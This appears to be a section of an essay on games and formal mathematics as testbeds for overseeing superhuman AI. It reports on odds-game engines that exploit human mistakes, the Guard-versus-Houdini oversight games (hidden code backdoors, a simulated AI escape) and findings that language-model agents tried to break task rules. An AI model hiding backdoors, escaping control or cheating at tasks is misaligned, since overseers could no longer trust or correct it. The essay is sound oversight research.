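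Some important work, especially software development, does allow cheap trials. Failures in games also carry over better than successes do, because games offer favourable conditions, including plentiful trials, that other work may lack. KataGo's developer had a fixed goal, almost unlimited trials and a flaw he could describe in a sentence, yet new attacks still got past the repairs. A similar repair is unlikely to be easier where each trial is slow and expensive. However, the weakness involving rings of stones may be peculiar to Go, and an attacker would also get fewer trials.

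### When part of the board is hidden

Every piece on a chessboard is visible, so the judge of a debate about a position can check many claims by looking at the board. Tools that test chess commentary also rely on this visibility. A manager who asks an AI system about a rival company's plans cannot check the answer this way, because the plans are hidden.

Fog of War chess removes this advantage. Each player sees only her own pieces and the squares they can move to, and she wins by capturing the enemy king, which may never have seen the attacker. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. It won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player and 97 of 100 against weaker ones. On each turn it works like this:

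1. Keep a list of every position that fits what it has seen so far, usually up to a million.
2. Pick a few hundred of them at random, and build a tree of continuations that also reuses work from the previous turn. Stockfish 14 scores the positions where the tree stops.
3. Compute an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own.
4. Use the equilibrium to decide which branches to extend, then compute it again, until time runs out.
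5. Play a move from the resulting strategy, sometimes choosing at random among two or three.

Suppose a hidden rook can attack on the left or the right, and the defender can guard only one side. If she always guards the left, an opponent who has studied her games will attack on the right. If she picks a side at random, with equal odds, she stops half of the attacks on average, whatever the opponent does. Guarding the left is then not a mistake, even when she loses to an attack on the right, but researchers who used Stockfish afterwards to find the best move on the full board would mark it as one.

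Zhang and Sandholm also note that even a perfect player would occasionally lose to someone who moves at random, so one such loss wouldn't prove that Obscuro plays badly. (It won all 1,000 of its games against a random opponent.) Long matches can still show which of two programs is stronger. But the grandmaster study and the weak-to-strong puzzles graded single moves, and neither has an obvious counterpart here.

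Experiments with advisers would transfer more easily. An adviser could claim that a bishop probably stands behind a certain pawn. The player couldn't check this, but the researchers could, because they see the full board. Over many games, the researchers could measure whether the adviser's claims were true as often as it said they would be, and whether players noticed when they weren't.

### When the engine plays against the person

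An ordinary game engine doesn't hide concepts from a probe, behave better when tested, or otherwise work against its overseer. Nearly all the encouraging results about interpreting networks and catching contradictions come from such systems, so they are weak evidence about systems that do. Experiments such as Deception Chess include deliberate deception, but by people who improvised their lies.

Odds games, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing, give an idea of how much an engine gains from training against human weaknesses. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur who estimated their own rating at about 1100, describes playing odds games against Stockfish 14. They won nine out of ten games when Stockfish started without its queen. Stockfish won about half the games when it started without its two bishops. When only a rook was missing, titotal needed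 about 50 games to win one. They concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any advantage in intelligence, but acknowledged that the games reveal very little about how large the resource advantage would have to be outside chess.

The result depended heavily on the choice of engine. Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent replies perfectly, and a side without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it plays. The search therefore does little to favor moves that are hard for the opponent to answer.

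The developers of Leela trained networks specifically for odds games. In the training games, Leela started a knight down against an engine that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). One of the resulting programs, LeelaQueenOdds, plays without a queen and is a far harder opponent than Stockfish. In games with three minutes a side and two extra seconds a move, a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to score half the points when Leela had White, and 2607 when it had Black. These figures come from a statistical survey cited by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project (*I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*).

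titotal's blitz rating on the same site was 1200. By the Elo formula, a player 1,400 points below the break-even rating would score about one point in 3,000 games. The formula is unreliable at such distances, and titotal doesn't mention a time limit, which would have made the games against Stockfish easier. Even so, the difference between the two engines is enormous.

More search can even weaken an engine that assumes perfect replies. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how often Leela beat a fixed opponent at queen odds with two kinds of search:

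| Positions searched per move | Ordinary MCTS | Search that assumes a fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With enough search, the ordinary version finds the refutation of each of its own traps and stops setting them. Joshi's version explores the opponent's replies normally for a small number of visits, then freezes each reply's share of the visits and picks replies at random in those proportions. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search while the engine searches deeper. The adversary that beat KataGo modelled its opponent in a similar way.

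In the comments on a LessWrong copy of titotal's post *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, KataGo's main developer describes a way to train a system to exploit human-like weakness without any model of people. In some of KataGo's self-play games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides have this information. The stronger side learns to steer towards positions in which a shallow search goes wrong. Because both sides use the same network, the weaker side soon learns to avoid any particular trick, so mainly general strategies keep working.

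The odds games show that a test can badly underestimate a system that hasn't trained against people. Using Stockfish to estimate how strong a person with an extra queen must be to beat a superhuman engine would have given an answer wrong by more than a thousand rating points. Tests with improvised liars may be just as misleading, because a hostile chess adviser, like an engine giving odds, would need a model of human mistakes.

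Leela's scores probably overstate its strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who start winning may move on to harder odds while those who lose keep trying, and that many may copy the program's quick pace and play worse than usual. But Leela was still hard to beat when prize money was at stake. In a 2026 challenge, it played fast games against grandmasters, starting without its queen while they started without a knight. Several failed to come out ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, did so, by 20 to 14.

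Extra time helps people a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which people had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played quickly and without one rook. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. In blitz against top grandmasters at the same odds, its performance rating had been 2909. A supervisor with time to think is therefore much harder to beat, but still has to be very careful. Every player who won in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured with Stockfish, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90 percent.

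General AI systems can also fail outside the game, in ways that a pure game engine cannot. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents tasked with winning at chess or Go sometimes tried to break the rules of the task. They did so in 0 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model.

### How much does the gap in strength matter?

Within a single game, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. Engels and colleagues tried to find a similar rule for oversight. They treat oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to prevent or detect some harm, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Language models play both roles, and in each game a model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The Elo formula converts the difference between the two players' ratings into the Guard's chance of success.

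The researchers then compare these ratings with a measure of general ability, g, taken from a site where people vote on models' answers. They expect three stages:

- Below some level g₁, the model can't play the game properly, and its rating stays at a minimum, E₁.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α is how much a point of general ability is worth in this game.
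- Above g₂, it plays as well as anyone can, and its rating stops rising.

The test of this prediction used a counting game in which two players take turns adding from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can always leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 is certain to win. Once models were capable enough to find this strategy, further general ability did not help them. The weakest models fitted the predicted curve less well.

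The main experiments used four oversight games. These are the estimated chances that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of five find the one hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading two opposing arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
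| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping during five simulated months | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These figures already assume the best number of intermediate steps. A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one, but the chain fails if any step fails. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first Guard, a point of general ability is worth one point in both roles, and the game favours the Guard by 400 points when both sides are equally able. In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind after counting that advantage, and succeeds 9 percent of the time. With four steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76 percent of the time, so all four succeed 33 percent of the time. With eight steps, each Guard succeeds 85 percent of the time, but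 the overall chance drops to 27 percent. If the game favours the Houdini when both sides are equally able, adding steps only lowers the overall chance of success.

How ratings changed with ability is more informative than the success rates. In Debate, more able models were better judges but gained nothing as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected no gain for debaters because they argue against each other. In Backdoor Code, more able Houdinis won more often, but only because their altered programs more often worked as intended. Guards found working backdoors no harder to spot when a more able model had written them. A gap in general ability can therefore have different effects in different tasks, which is one reason not to apply a figure from chess to anything else. PGR also followed different patterns in chess and language tasks.

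The success rates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of models from 2025 or earlier and treat the steps in a chain as independent. The researchers also told the models to deceive instead of training them to. Given how LeelaQueenOdds performed, we should expect a trained Houdini to do better, perhaps by a lot.

### Mathematics as a rival testbed

In mathematics, a program can check an answer exactly, whereas in chess it can usually only estimate how good a move is. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. AI systems now also prove theorems that experts had failed to prove, so mathematics has the gap in ability needed to test scalable oversight.

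In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. The theorem, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two also differ only in their plus and minus signs. The theorem implies that the permanent over ordinary numbers has no fast method like the one for the determinant, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs eventually exceeds every polynomial in the size of the table.

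*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that for more than forty years, nobody had proved that computing the permanent of an m-by-m table takes more than about m² log m steps. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had.

Anthropic's proof fills 70 pages, and its Lean version is 73,000 lines long. A supervisor doesn't need to follow any of those lines. But as 新智元 points out, Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant, with the right definitions and no extra assumptions. People have to judge that by reading the statement, which is far less work than checking the proof and doesn't get harder when the proof is harder to find.

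Formal proof therefore solves much of the oversight problem for such theorems, because the supervisor no longer has to judge the argument, but it doesn't help her understand it. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists quantum parallel repetition among ten problems that an internal OpenAI model solved. The problem is to determine how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum-entangled particles have to win many copies of a game at once. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker result in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the AI's proof is correct, since it has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He calls OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". Chess experts were in much the same position when endgame databases first gave them perfect moves without reasons.

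To study supervision with mathematics, researchers have to hide the proof checker from the supervisor. They could give her ordinary written proofs, some with planted errors, let her question an AI about them, and use Lean to score her verdicts. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments had a similar design. Such tests have two large advantages over chess. Researchers can study the general models that people need to supervise, and these models argue in words.

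Games still offer several things that formal mathematics doesn't:

- **Degrees of error.** A chess move can be slightly worse than another or lose at once, and an engine can estimate the difference. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and its verdict doesn't show whether a failed attempt was close or whether a theorem was worth proving.
- **A common scale.** Mathematics has nothing like Elo ratings to place a student and a system that proves VP ≠ VNP on one ladder.
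- **Confident mistakes.** Lean rejects an invalid step, however convincing it looks. KataGo's confidence in a doomed ring is the kind of error that a supervisor most needs to practise catching.
- **Willing people.** Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025, almost 700,000 of them at queen odds. Few people could judge a research-level proof, and their time is expensive.

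A game engine also cannot argue for its moves in words, so researchers can first measure what a player learns from the moves alone and then add a language model that argues for them. This separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of persuasion, which a general model always combines.

### Are toy experiments worth running?

A broader objection is that toy models of superhuman skill can't teach us much about AI, because no possible result could change anyone's mind about the questions that matter. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* raised this objection to the Stockfish games, arguing that we can learn basically nothing about what people would need to defeat a powerful AI in the real world from how much material an amateur needs to beat Stockfish. Another commenter granted the flaws but replied that the experiment took far fewer resources than almost any other on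 the subject, and that it was good to encourage people to start.

The objection is right that the value of a queen is no basis for inferring anything about real conflicts. But the games also show how a misleading result can be corrected. The first experiment was easy to run, and commenters could explain what was wrong with it: Stockfish wasn't trying to exploit a weak opponent. One suggested using records of human games to build an engine that would, and LeelaQueenOdds later showed that the commenters were right. This kind of correction is much slower when each experiment needs a frontier model and months of work.

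An experiment also has to address the right worry. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* expresses doubt about plans to confine powerful AI systems while they do safety research, on the grounds that people can't easily tell good research from research that an AI has learned to make look good. Odds games can't test that concern. The experiments with chess advisers and commentary come closer, since they test whether a weaker judge can recognise good work.

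A small experiment would show how a player's ability to tell better advice from worse changes as the engines advising her get stronger, before researchers add deception or verbal explanations. The player sees the moves that two engines recommend and chooses between them without knowing which engine is stronger. The researchers compare her results with those she gets using each engine alone. If she can tell the engines apart, she should do almost as well as with the better one. The researchers then repeat the experiment with stronger pairs, moving from engines rated 1800 and 2100 to engines rated 2700 and 3300.

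Whether a player can tell a stronger engine from a weaker one by a single recommendation depends on how games are won. Suppose a game is the sum of 30 equally important moves. A lead of 300 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.85 over the whole game, but on a single move the lead is only 300 ÷ √30, or about 55 points, which gives 0.58. The player could hardly ever tell the engines apart from one recommendation. If a few critical moves decide most games instead, the engines will look alike on most moves and differ clearly on the critical ones. Chess seems to be at least partly like this, since a single well-timed move from a strong engine can greatly improve a weaker one's results.

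A player might also side with the worse engine because its moves look more like her own. If she turned out to choose no better than chance between every pair of engines far above her level, a second adviser would help a supervisor only if the advisers could also show the supervisor why one of them was wrong.
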